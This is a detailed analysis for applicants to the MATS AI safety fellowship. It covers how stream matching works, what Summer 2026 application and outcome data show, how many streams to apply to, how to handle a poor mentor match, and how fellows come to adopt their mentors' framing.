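Such opportunities to gain by misreporting are rare in practice, at least in the one large market that researchers have studied closely. Roth and Peranson (1999), in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, simulated the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals and found surprisingly few, in part because each doctor can interview at only a small fraction of the hospitals. *How It Works*, by National Matching Services, a company that runs matches for professional training programs, cites their work for the estimate that only about 0.1% of matches would change if programs proposed instead of applicants.

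Under some other methods, an applicant who ranks too competitive a stream first can lose a place they would otherwise have got in another. One such method is immediate acceptance, in which each stream first fills its places from the people who ranked it first, and those places are final. In the example above, X would take Ben and Y would take Chloe in the first round, leaving Ana with Z, her last choice. If she had ranked Y first, Y would have taken her.

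MATS doesn't state on its page which algorithm it uses or which side proposes. A few details fit ordinary deferred acceptance, such as the single offer and the lack of a limit on streams. A limit would matter because people who can list only three places have a reason to use one on a safe option. These details would also fit other methods, though, and staff may well adjust the result by hand.

It is also unclear whether mentors see how applicants have ranked them. Gale and Shapley noticed this problem in college admissions, where an applicant might fear, "perhaps not without reason", that telling a college it was their third choice would hurt their chances. If mentors see the rankings and prefer people who put them first, ranking honestly can hurt an applicant's chances with the other mentors, which the theory doesn't account for. Applicants could ask MATS whether mentors see the order, and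 whether the program ever gives priority to people who ranked a stream first. If the answer to both is no, they can safely rank honestly.

Honest ranking still seems best for applicants who don't know how the matching works. To gain by ranking differently, they would have to guess both the method and everyone else's rankings, and a wrong guess can lose them the stream they wanted most.

Many people misrank their options even when they have nothing to gain. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Essex in which 1,022 participants were each given an order of preference over schools. In the basic version, only 29% submitted exactly that order under deferred acceptance, which gives people no reason to misreport. About the same share, 28%, did so under immediate acceptance, where misreporting can help.

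Applicants often make the mistake of leaving out places that seem out of reach. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025), on the economics of matching markets, cites evidence that Chilean college applicants omit courses they are unlikely to get into, even when they have room left on their lists. If adding a course takes no extra effort or money, omitting it can only hurt them. MATS applications do take extra work, because each stream has its own questions. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a review of research on school admissions, includes application costs among the reasons that people's lists depart from their true preferences. An applicant may sensibly decide not to spend a weekend on a research proposal for a stream that is very unlikely to take them. But once they have written the proposal, they should rank the stream according to how much they want it.

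### How Summer 2026 applicants fared

*MATS fellow selection*, the unsigned analysis of the program's application data, is dated May 10, 2026 and covers the Summer 2026 round in detail. Several of its written conclusions contradict its tables, so the figures here come from the tables. The matching process may have changed since the analysis was written.

In that round 108 people accepted an offer. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* shows where the stream they joined stood on their own list:

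| Place on the applicant's list | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| Not on the list | 18 | 17% |

Of the 108, 66 (61%) joined one of their top three streams. Most or all of the 18 in the last row seem not to have submitted a list, and without them the share is 73%. But the table leaves out people who turned down an offer, and they may have done so because it came from a stream they had ranked low. MATS made 126 offers, so even if none of the 18 offers missing from the table came from a top-three stream, just over half of all offers did.

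Twenty-four people joined their fourth choice or lower, which is a good reason to rank more than three streams. Some of them would probably not have been matched if they had stopped at three.

Getting ranked by a stream was harder than getting an offer once ranked. Of the 519 people who reached an interview, work test or similar stage, streams ranked 189, or just over a third. Two thirds of those ranked (126 people) got offers, and the other 63 went on the waiting list.

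Most of the 189 people ranked probably appeared on only one or two streams' lists. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers the 25 streams that ranked at least five people, excluding Neel Nanda's, which ran its own selection. Their lists had 206 entries in total, not many more than the number of people ranked. How applicants rank streams matters a lot for the few whom several streams want, but makes no difference for someone whom only one stream wants, because they will get that stream or nothing.

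### Whether applying to more streams helps

People who applied to more streams were generally more likely to end up on at least one stream's list. These figures come from MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, where the average score is the central score described above:

| Streams applied to | People | Average score | Share that at least one stream ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
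| 1–2 | 219 | 1.29 | 5.5% |
| 3–5 | 246 | 1.37 | 18.7% |
| 6–10 | 292 | 2.07 | 17.5% |
| 11–15 | 142 | 2.32 | 26.8% |
| 16–20 | 78 | 2.67 | 29.5% |
| Over 20 | 82 | 2.51 | 23.2% |

Stronger applicants tend to apply to more streams, perhaps because more streams suit them or because they are more confident. The people in the 16–20 row had an average score about twice that of the people in the top row, and would probably have done better even with the same number of applications. Applying to 18 streams instead of one would therefore not necessarily raise a person's chance from 5.5% to 29.5%. The table can't show how much of that difference comes from the number of applications and how much from the applicant's strength.

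The American medical match has the same problem on a larger scale. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which runs it, reports in *Impact of Length of Rank Order List on Match Results* (2026) that applicants who got a place that year had ranked 12.00 programs on average, while those who did not had ranked 3.88. But hospitals only rank doctors they have interviewed, so doctors usually list the places that interviewed them. Good candidates get more interviews and so have longer lists. The NRMP also cautions that many factors affect list length.

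One way to separate the two influences is to compare people with similar scores. Applicants to 3–5 streams had nearly the same average score as applicants to one or two, yet were more than three times as likely to be ranked by a stream. This suggests that applying to a few more streams helps. But people who applied to 6–10 streams did no better than those who applied to 3–5, despite having much higher scores.

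The analysis also uses a logistic regression to estimate how the number of streams and the score each relate to the odds of a ranking, holding the other constant. It describes the effect of more applications as small and the score as the main factor. However, the coefficient for the number of streams is larger, at 0.28 compared with 0.19 for the score. The coefficients are on a common scale, so each gives the effect of a typical difference in that factor. Judging from the table, a typical difference in the number of streams is about seven. Seven more applications would therefore raise the odds by about a third, which would take someone with an 18% chance to roughly 22%, so it is fair to call the effect modest.

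Even 0.28 may be too high. The score is only a rough measure of an applicant's strength, and applicants with strengths it misses, such as an excellent reference, may also apply to more streams. The score was designed for Empirical applicants, but the sample appears to include people from every track, and some tracks had far fewer streams to apply to.

This part of the analysis covers 1,059 people who applied to streams, but the total given elsewhere for those who reached the mentors is only 804. If the other 255 dropped out before any mentor read their applications, and most had chosen only one or two streams, the 5.5% would make short lists look worse than they were.

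A fairer test would compare people who applied to different numbers of streams for reasons unrelated to their ability, for instance because MATS had set each person a random limit. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

### Different streams look for different skills

The central score treated all Empirical streams alike, but the mentors did not all want the same people. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts the streams into groups by subject and estimates how strongly each skill went with a place on at least one list in the group. A larger positive number means a stronger link, and a negative one means that people with more of the skill were less likely to be ranked:

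| | Interpretability | Capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| People who applied | 604 | 699 | 627 |
| Share that the group ranked | 6.8% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| Relevant research skills | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
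| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

Interpretability mentors strongly favoured mathematics, followed by relevant research skills. Control and oversight mentors leaned towards software engineering and soft skills. No skill stood out for capability evaluations mentors, and the model predicted their choices least well. According to the written summary, control and oversight mentors counted mathematics heavily against applicants, but the table has a small positive number for mathematics in that group.

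These estimates are rough because each group ranked only 41 to 60 people and the model had full scores for only about half the applicants. The −0.43 may be an accident of how MATS scored soft skills, since it seems unlikely that evaluations mentors dislike good communicators. The large figure for mathematics in interpretability is easier to trust because the work uses mathematics. Someone with a strong mathematical background should probably include some interpretability streams if the subject interests them at all.

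Streams also varied within these groups. Of the 25 streams with at least five names on their lists, 16 tended to put people with higher central scores nearer the top, seven tended to put them nearer the bottom, and two showed no pattern. The median list had only seven names, so some of the variation is surely due to chance.

Applicants who did badly in the central assessments but still reached the mentors also have a chance of being ranked. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides the Empirical applicants who got that far into ten groups by score. Streams ranked 38% of the top tenth, but also 19% of the bottom tenth and 30% of the third from the bottom. According to the text, people in the lowest groups are essentially never ranked, but this was true only of the fourth tenth from the bottom, at 1.6%. Some low scorers may have reached the mentors by a special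 route, which would make them unusual. Still, mentors evidently saw strengths in these people that the score didn't capture, and applications predict mentors' later ratings only weakly.

### How many streams, and in what order

Most people should probably apply to between five and ten streams. The case for applying to more than one or two is fairly strong. Among people with similar scores, those who applied to more streams were much more likely to be ranked, and 24 of the people who joined in Summer 2026 joined their fourth choice or lower. Beyond about ten, the evidence is too confounded to show how much each extra application helps, and each one takes time that could go into a better answer for a stream near the top of the applicant's list.

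That range should depend on the person's situation. Someone with a specialised interest may find only three suitable streams, particularly in a small track, and has no reason to add unsuitable ones. Someone whose skills suit many mentors, and who can reuse a good answer, might reasonably apply to fifteen. A joint stream like Anthropic's is an efficient choice because one application reaches a large group of mentors. MATS let people who applied to it in Summer 2026 name the mentors they were most interested in.

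Since MATS makes only one offer, each stream on the list should be one the applicant would join. Applicants can decide whether to include a low-ranked stream by asking whether they would rather spend three months in it or reapply in a later round. MATS says that an earlier application doesn't count against anyone, and *MATS fellow selection* found that returning applicants did better than first-time ones, mainly because more of them got through the early stages.

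Applicants should rank streams in their true order of preference, regardless of their chances of getting in. NRMP's *Ranking Programs in the Main Residency Match* gives American doctors the same advice, and tells them to "Go for your 'reach' program" while including at least one safer choice. The safer choice protects applicants wherever it is on the list, so they don't need to move it up.

The software engineer in London from the earlier comparison ranked David Lindner's stream first and Lee Sharkey's second. Her mathematics degree may help her more with interpretability streams like Sharkey's than with oversight streams. That is a reason to apply to a few more interpretability streams she would be happy in, but not to rank Sharkey's above Lindner's. Assuming that MATS uses deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, if Lindner's stream turns her down, she will have the same chance with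 Sharkey's as if she had ranked it first. She should move Sharkey's up only if she learns something that makes her prefer it.

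## Testing the match early, and what to do when it is poor

A mentor who ranks an applicant highly is guessing how well that person will do. Written applications are weak evidence, so both sides still have a lot to learn when the work starts. Some streams let people try the work before committing to it, and fellows in other streams can treat their first few weeks as a trial.

### How little applications predict

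During the program, MATS mentors rate fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares these ratings with information from the fellows' applications, using a separate regression for each cohort:

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation in mentors' ratings that applications explained |
|---|---|---|
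| Winter 2024-25 | 57 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% |

The accompanying text gives the figure as below 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* also lists smaller samples for the first two cohorts, with 37 and 58 fellows.

Even the percentages in the table are probably too high, because a regression on a small sample always fits some of the noise. With 57 people, three to five irrelevant facts about each would explain 5–9% of the variation by chance. The Winter 2024-25 model used about that many facts (a programming test, education and counts of relevant skills), so its 8% may be due to chance alone. The later models added reviewers' scores for things like publication record and research independence. After the standard correction for the number of predictors, they explain about a quarter of the variation in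 Summer 2025 and 12–15% in Winter 2026.

On the other hand, only admitted fellows have mentor ratings, and nearly all of them had good applications. An application can be useful for turning away weak candidates and still not separate the good from the very good. For example, according to *MATS fellow selection*, programming test scores predicted fairly well who would be admitted but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings.

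MATS attributes much of the remaining variation to what happens after application, such as the fit with the mentor and the choice of project. This is plausible, but the analysis doesn't test it, and bad luck with experiments, illness or a strict mentor could produce the same figures. The four scores mentors give also overlap heavily. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation across them, so a mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to mark them up on everything. A proper test of fit would need two or more mentors to rate the same fellows after working with them, and nobody seems to have published one.

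A fellow who struggles in the first month shouldn't conclude much about their ability from that. The mentor had little information when choosing them, and the two may work badly together.

### Trying the work before committing

Neel Nanda's stream has the most thorough trial. Applicants first spend about 12 hours researching an interpretability problem. About 32 people then join a paid five-week online exploration phase, and about 8 of them continue to the in-person program. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists the exploration phase as February 2 to March 6, with decisions in mid-March and the main program starting on June 1.

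In the 2025 round, the first three weeks were part-time. Participants read papers, went to talks and did small projects of a few days each, mostly deciding for themselves how to spend the time. They then worked full-time in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and Nanda chose people largely based on the results.

Five weeks of this is enough for most people to find out whether they like doing interpretability research day to day, including when nothing works. They also learn how well they work with a partner. One participant who wasn't selected in an earlier round said it had helped them understand whether they wanted to stay in the area. Participants learn much less about Nanda as a supervisor, because one mentor can't give more than thirty people the attention that the final pairs will get. Nanda also warns that some people find the competition very stressful, so someone who hates the sprint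 may hate competing for a place rather than the research itself.

About three quarters of participants aren't selected, so the trial has to be worth doing for its own sake. Nanda says the median participant rated it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In the summer 2025 round, five of those not selected found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. For Arthur Conmy's stream, Conmy interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*.

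The sprint also seems to select different people than the central application does. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of Nanda's trainees through the Summer 2026 round. Fourteen failed the central screen, but a stream still ranked eight of them. No stream ranked any of the 892 other Empirical applicants who failed and had no special route forward. Some or all of the eight may have been Nanda's own choices, so we can't tell from this comparison which method finds better researchers.

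Fellows in the Anthropic stream have a trial week after they arrive, in which they try out pitched projects. According to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitched projects in Summer 2026. The person who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at important points.

In a week, fellows can run a quick experiment and discover that the data doesn't exist or that the idea has an obvious flaw, but they can't see how a mentor behaves after a month of disappointing results. They can still learn something about the mentor by taking a small finding to the person who pitched the project and seeing how they respond. A useful reply within a day or two is a good sign. MATS doesn't publish how often fellows get their first-choice project.

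Other mentors let fellows sample problems within a stream, as the London theory mentor does. A fellow in the shard theory stream in early 2026 spent about five of the twelve weeks on small experiments and looking for a project, and believed that most teams took two weeks at most. Sampling is a good way to test the problems and to see how the mentor judges ideas, which is hard to learn from a paper. But the fellow has already joined the stream, so sampling doesn't let them leave a mentor who is a poor match. Five weeks of exploring also leaves only seven to produce something.

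### The training phase that MATS dropped

In summer 2023, MATS gave its whole cohort a month of training before the main program. The shared part was Alignment 201, a general course on alignment research with four discussion sessions. About a quarter of the 69 participants attended none of the sessions, and about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading, and some told their fellows to give the course a low priority. Participants rated it 6.8 out of 10 on average.

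MATS replaced Alignment 201 the following winter with its own weekly discussions of AI strategy, according to MATS's *Winter 2024*. MATS explained that the course had to accommodate remote participants with little time and a shortage of trained facilitators, so it was unlikely to be the best one for full-time fellows. Poor attendance probably also contributed to the decision. The median fellow went to four of the seven new discussions, and more than half wanted fewer of them, so MATS planned to make them opt-in.

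For most people the training phase was a course, and they learned little from it about whether they suited their mentor. The exceptions were two streams whose mentors used it for a further round of selection. Nanda kept a separate training phase when MATS dropped the shared one, and the current exploration phase closely resembles it.

### How fellows rate their mentors

Most fellows seem happy with their mentors. The average rating was 8.0 out of 10 in summer 2023 and 8.1 in winter 2023-24. In the winter cohort, 38% of fellows called mentorship the most valuable part of the program.

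Averages like these can hide a fair number of poor matches. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, but 28% did not. The less useful mentors generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. The most useful mentors had plenty of time and experience, and several of them worked on safety at large AI companies, so a demanding job doesn't rule out good mentoring.

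Alumni who had a bad time may have been less likely to reply, and everyone surveyed attended before MATS introduced research managers. There don't seem to be comparable public ratings for recent cohorts.

A poor mentor also doesn't necessarily ruin the program. In the same survey, 82% of alumni rated their peers as highly as 72% rated mentorship. But one respondent found MATS slightly negative overall and left feeling they had no place in the field.

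### Signs of a poor match

Vague direction is probably the easiest sign to misread. Mentors in the shard theory stream expected fellows not to have a project in week four, but a fellow in that position would be in trouble in a stream that normally assigns projects. Vague direction is a problem mainly when the fellow and mentor disagree about who is supposed to set it. One fellow in winter 2023-24 had problems with both of their mentors. The first wanted them to write code without discussing the larger questions, which the fellow realised too late. The second left the direction so open that the fellow mostly worked alone.

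An absent mentor is easier to spot. Another fellow in that cohort had a remote mentor, and in the last two or three weeks they met once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly for updates. The mentor was supportive and introduced the fellow to other people but gave almost no help with the project. MATS now promises an hour a week. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a research manager in London, describes half an hour as the default, though this may partly reflect the extension phase, when mentors usually give less time. Some fellows do well with little contact. One with an uninvolved mentor valued the freedom and got enough advice from another fellow and a research manager.

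Fellows can also cause part of the problem by hiding their difficulties, which they have a motive to do because they need the mentor's endorsement for an extension. A fellow who spends the day before each meeting making the results look better, or who leaves out the experiment that failed, loses the help that the meeting is meant to provide. This can happen even with a good mentor, but if the fellow has been frank and the mentor reacted badly, the match is probably poor.

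Finally, the fellow may be unable to justify the project. MATS has traditionally asked for a research plan halfway through the program. In 2023-24 the plan had to describe a danger from AI, a theory of change (an account of how the research would reduce that danger) and the planned work. Fellows in summer 2023 lost the most marks on the danger and the theory of change, so difficulty with these sections is common and may only mean that the fellow needs practice. It is more worrying if the fellow still doesn't believe the reasoning after the mentor has explained it twice, because they may be in the wrong research agenda, which more meetings won't fix.

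### Asking the mentor for more

It is best to start with the remedies that take the least time and are least likely to strain relations with the mentor, because the program is short and the mentor's opinion will matter afterwards. In a 2025 MATS survey of alumni, 21 of the 123 respondents said a mentor's reference had helped their careers.

The easiest step is to ask the mentor for more help. In summer 2023, 55% of the fellows asked thought their mentor probably or definitely wouldn't give them extra support time. The following winter, MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent extra time doing what research managers did, and 43% said they probably or almost certainly would. The two questions went to different cohorts, but the mentors' answers are encouraging enough to make asking worthwhile.

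A specific request is easier to grant than a general one. "Could you read these two pages before Thursday?" takes the mentor twenty minutes, while a request for more guidance could mean anything. Sometimes the fellow needs a different kind of meeting rather than a longer one. One mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a research manager said the fellows would prefer it. If the mentor is mostly unavailable, it also helps to answer their messages quickly, since they probably have a few free minutes when they write.

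### Using the research manager

If asking doesn't work, or the fellow can't face asking, the research manager is the next person to try. *About my Job*, by someone who was a research manager for MATS in London in 2025, mostly with fellows in the extension phase, describes weekly meetings of about half an hour, plus about an hour of follow-up per fellow. In the meetings, the manager and fellow discuss progress and wellbeing, question the next experiments and set goals. They also prepare for the mentor meeting by working out what the fellow most needs from it, which is particularly useful when that meeting is short.

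Research managers can also take a fellow's side within MATS and help with conflicts. They should challenge a fellow's plans too, although *About my Job* describes this as harder than being supportive and suggests that too little criticism early on could let someone drift into uninformative experiments. A fellow who suspects the project is going nowhere should say so and ask the manager to argue with them.

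The role began as a trial in autumn 2023 with the fellows mentored by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Each week a staff member asked them how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing they needed and whether they had any feedback for Perez. Perez received a summary and said the notes supplied almost all the value of individual check-ins. MATS had previously offered optional, strictly confidential coaching, and the coaches rarely spoke to mentors. The new arrangement makes it easier to repair a bad working relationship but is less private. MATS said managers would share information with the fellow's consent, and *About my Job* describes removing anything sensitive from the notes. It is still sensible to agree at the first meeting on what the manager will pass on.

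In winter 2023-24, the median fellow estimated that research management had let them accomplish 10% more and given them ten extra productive hours over ten weeks. These are guesses about what would have happened without it, but they suggest a modest benefit for most fellows. The benefit was probably larger for those who were struggling. Managers can't fully replace a mentor's technical advice, and 40% of mentors who worked with a research manager thought the manager would do better with more research experience.

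In 2023 ERA, a fellowship for research on existential risks, divided this work the way MATS does, with mentors providing subject expertise and research managers overseeing the project.

### Finding a second mentor

A research manager who can't answer the technical questions may know someone who can. This is easiest in large shared streams. Projects in the Anthropic stream sometimes have co-mentors, some of whom MATS says are as involved as the primary mentor. Elsewhere the second mentor might be an older PhD student who works with the first, a fellow in another stream, or someone who wrote a paper the project builds on. When the shard theory fellow had questions about an AI safety paper, they found they could usually message its authors directly on MATS's Slack.

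In the 2024 alumni survey, 54% said they had met a mentor or adviser through MATS. The figure may include their official mentors, so it doesn't show how many found a second one. Fellows who approach a second mentor should start with a small request, such as half an hour on one problem. They should also tell the first mentor, who will usually be glad of the help and might otherwise hear about it from someone else.

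### Changing the project

If the mentor is a good match but the project isn't, the fellow should propose another project within the same agenda. One of the main ways Nanda offers to help fellows is in knowing when to abandon a dead end, and a good mentor won't take the suggestion as an insult. The proposal will go better if the fellow brings a result that counts against the old project and a small first experiment for the new one.

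A fellow who changes direction in week three loses little work, but one who changes in week eight may end up with two unfinished projects and nothing to show when applying for the extension. More fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to their careers at the end of the summer 2023 program than at the start. The next winter the number fell, and MATS suspected that fellows had changed direction less often and concentrated on work they could publish. Some mentors encourage frequent changes because they think it develops judgement about what to work on. This is reasonable for a fellow who doesn't need a paper soon.

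After the halfway point, narrowing the project is usually better than replacing it, because a careful negative result on one small question is more useful to the fellow than a better project left one-third finished.

### Changing stream

MATS reported that in summer 2023, fellows occasionally moved to another stream when its mentor better fitted their interests and needs. It didn't say how many, and there seems to be no public figure for any cohort. MATS's FAQ doesn't describe a procedure for switching.

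The main obstacle to a transfer is finding a mentor with room for another fellow. In winter 2023-24, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have left less time for their current fellows. A mentor who has already given the fellow informal advice is more likely to agree, which is another reason to look for a second mentor first. The fellow should then ask the research manager whether a transfer is possible, what would happen to their funding and computing budget, and who would endorse them for an extension.

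Moving to another stream makes most sense in the first three or four weeks, if the fellow doubts the whole research agenda or can't work with the mentor. Later, a fellow with a merely disappointing mentor will probably do better to finish a small piece of work and look for a different mentor in a second fellowship.

This order doesn't apply to harassment or other serious misconduct. A fellow shouldn't start by negotiating with the person responsible. MATS has a form that only its two executive directors can read, and another that goes only to its board.

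## How quickly fellows take on the mentor's framing

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly fellows adopt a mentor's framing of the alignment problem, which includes which dangers matter, which questions are worth asking and what counts as progress. Fellows work with one mentor for about three months, and often much longer. Indirect evidence suggests that they pick up the mentor's skills and way of choosing problems within weeks. It is much less clear whether their beliefs about the dangers change as fast, partly because many already agreed with the mentor before they arrived.

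### Skills, problem choice and beliefs

Suppose the software engineer in London gets her first choice, David Lindner's stream on scheming. She will learn how to build a test for deception and how to tell a surprising result from a bug. She will also pick up a vocabulary and a sense of which problems to work on. After a month, when a model scores oddly low on a test, she may call it "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming) and want to check whether the model detected that it was being tested. She may also come to believe that scheming is a more likely cause of catastrophe than terrorists using AI to design a pathogen.

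She could acquire any of these without the others. Many people could run good experiments on scheming while thinking pathogens are the bigger problem. One critic of MATS has said that by the end of a program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Someone who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought this was partly true, but that most fellows were very concerned about the risk. "Half" is surely a loose estimate, but if it is roughly right, many fellows do the research without absorbing the usual reasons for it.

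Newcomers can check skills much more easily than beliefs. They can see whether their code runs, and a colleague can spot a bad experiment, but nothing that happens in twelve weeks is likely to show whether scheming or pathogens will matter more.

### Agreement before the program starts

The engineer already worried about models that deceive their developers, which is one reason she ranked Lindner first. If she leaves the program convinced that scheming matters, Lindner may have had little to do with it. Like her, most fellows join a stream they had ranked.

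MATS also seems to select partly on beliefs. In the Summer 2026 application, it asked people to rank AI risks and scored their answers from 0 to 100 by how closely they matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the 2,199 applicants who had a score into five groups:

| Group by score | Applicants | Average score | Share that at least one stream ranked |
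|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% |

The highest fifth did about four times as well as the lowest. Some of this gap probably reflects knowledge rather than agreement, since strong applicants may have read more about AI risk.

MATS concludes that most of the effect comes from the earlier stages, because people with low scores tend to drop out before any mentor sees them. Its figures only weakly support this. In the full pool, a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream had ranked would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among Empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, the figure would be 61%. The difference is within the margin of error, so the mentors' own choices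 seem to have favoured much the same people.

The reference order is from MATS, not from any particular mentor. The table is therefore evidence that fellows arrive sharing the program's general priorities, but it doesn't measure how close their views are to their own mentor's. A fellow who agrees with the mentor in week twelve may already have agreed in week one.

### The project and the weekly meeting

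After a fellow arrives, the project is probably the earliest influence on their framing, because the mentor usually helps choose it. MATS found that about a quarter of fellows in summer 2023 had total control over their research direction. Another quarter took a project from a list or had no choice, and the rest were somewhere in between.

A project can change how a fellow thinks even if nobody tries to persuade them. A fellow who spends forty hours a week measuring how often models sandbag will mostly read papers that treat sandbagging as important, and will have no particular reason to ask whether it is.

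Weekly feedback mainly teaches fellows how to choose problems. When a mentor calls one result boring and another worth a week's work, the fellow sees the mentor's judgement, often without the reasons. After enough of these examples, the fellow can guess what the mentor will say and starts making the same choices unprompted.

In winter 2023-24, MATS fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, and an average of three. At the median, that is about ten hours in the first half of the ten-week program. That seems enough to learn a mentor's preferences, but it leaves little time to question those preferences, since most of the hours go on the project.

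One fellow that winter said the mentor's advice about research directions was consistently good, and that their research would have been far less valuable had they worked alone. The fellow may well be right, but they never saw how their research would have turned out alone, and a newcomer who had followed confident bad advice might feel just as grateful after ten weeks.

Research managers can make fellows think harder about the mentor's framing. One fellow said their manager encouraged them to consider the theory of change and the reasons for the project. But a mentor in the same cohort liked having the manager check whether the fellow understood the bigger picture, which probably helped pass the framing on.

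### The research plan

In winter 2023-24, MATS marked the halfway research plan out of 100, with up to 20 points for the danger the project addressed, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned work. The median scores were 15, 32 and 32.

So, about five weeks into the stream, 60 of the 100 points depended on explaining why the project mattered. If the mentor helped choose the project, the mentor's explanation is the obvious one to use, and many newcomers won't have another. Writing it down may also make them more attached to it. I expect this is when many fellows first state the mentor's framing as their own.

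The plan can also counteract the mentor's influence, because other people read it. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans that winter, and a fellow who had only copied the mentor's reasoning might struggle to satisfy a grader from a different research area.

In later cohorts, plan graders and mentors seem to have valued rather different things. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares plan grades with mentors' ratings of the same fellows. The correlation (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect match) was 0.23 in Winter 2024-25 (72 fellows), 0.11 in Summer 2025 (98) and 0.06 in Winter 2026 (86). The samples are too small to tell whether the correlation really weakened, but it was never strong. Fellows may be able to write a convincing plan without impressing their mentor, or the grades may be mostly noise. Some mentors in summer 2023 told fellows to prioritize their research over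 the plan, which would also weaken the correlation.

### The mentor's endorsement

MATS considers the mentor's endorsement when deciding on extensions, so fellows have a reason to agree with the mentor, even if the mentor would never knowingly punish dissent.

In winter 2023-24, MATS asked mentors to rate each fellow's research taste and theory of change. It then asked how strongly the fellow should receive further support, given those ratings. Mentors have to judge a fellow's taste largely by their own. If a fellow in a scheming stream decides that scheming is unlikely and the project isn't worth continuing, a mentor who has thought about this for years and disagrees may honestly conclude that the fellow's theory of change is weak.

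The disagreement might affect other ratings, since the four scores that MATS collects from mentors tend to rise and fall together. This doesn't show that mentors give fellows lower scores for disagreeing, and nobody seems to have compared endorsements for fellows who agreed with their mentors and fellows who didn't.

A fellow in this position may keep quiet. MATS meant its earlier confidential coaching partly for problems that fellows wouldn't take to their mentor, and doubts about the whole agenda are an obvious example. A fellow can keep quiet without changing their mind, but then the mentor never hears the objection and can't answer it.

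The pressure may be fairly mild, since most fellows who apply for an extension get one. Some mentors would think more highly of a fellow who found a real flaw in their argument. Applicants can ask former fellows whether anyone in the stream openly disagreed with the agenda, and whether that person got an endorsement.

### What the surveys measured

MATS has asked fellows and alumni several times what they gained from the program:

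| Survey | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows, summer 2023 | Cohort of 60 | 61% said at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor |
| Fellows, winter 2023-24 | Cohort of 63, of whom 56 filled out the final survey | Average self-ratings out of 10 rose by 1.53 for technical skill, 1.93 for knowledge of other agendas, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for theory of change |
| Alumni, early to mid 2024 | 72 replies | 72% counted mentorship as a large part of the value, and 82% their peers |
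| Alumni, third quarter of 2025 | 123 replies | 32 credited better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference |

None of these figures measures whether fellows changed their views. A fellow can value a mentor for help with experiments and still reject the mentor's opinions about AI. The benefits that MATS lists in the 2025 survey don't include a change of view.

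The question about theory of change comes closest, but it measures how well developed a fellow's views are rather than their content. MATS reserved 10 out of 10 for people who understood many of the factors behind AI development and had a strong theory of change guiding their work. Two fellows in the scheming stream might both start at 5 with a vague worry about AI. One adopts the mentor's account in full, while the other becomes convinced, with good arguments, that the mentor is wrong and that pathogens matter more. Both might give themselves a 7 at the end, so the average would rise by two points even though one had accepted the mentor's view and the other had rejected it.

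The research taste question has the same gap. It covers how well fellows can change and improve their research direction independently, and a fellow could get better at this by imitating the mentor or by learning when to ignore them. There was also no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

The results are weak evidence that fellows gain skills faster than they change their beliefs. Technical skill rose more than research taste, which rose more than theory of change. The order was the same when MATS asked fellows in summer 2023 how much they had improved, with averages of 7.2, 6.9 and 5.9 out of 10. However, the questions differed too much for us to compare the sizes of the gains.

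Knowledge of other agendas rose most of all in the winter cohort. Fellows rated themselves, and the top score meant they could talk to a researcher from any major alignment organisation and pass as fluent in its agenda, which requires understanding but not agreement. By their own ratings, then, fellows on average didn't learn about one agenda at the expense of the rest. But a few fellows in summer 2023 rated themselves lower at the end than at the start. One researcher who had been through MATS suggested that these fellows might really know less, since the program had led this researcher to concentrate on a few areas and read less about everything else.

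MATS once used a scale that mentioned changed priorities, but it was for guest seminars. In winter 2023-24, a 10 meant the talk had significantly updated the fellow's research interests or priorities, and a 1 meant it wasn't worth attending. The average was 6.8. A useful talk that changed nobody's priorities could get that score, so the average isn't much help in measuring how much fellows' views shifted either.

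### Fellows' own accounts

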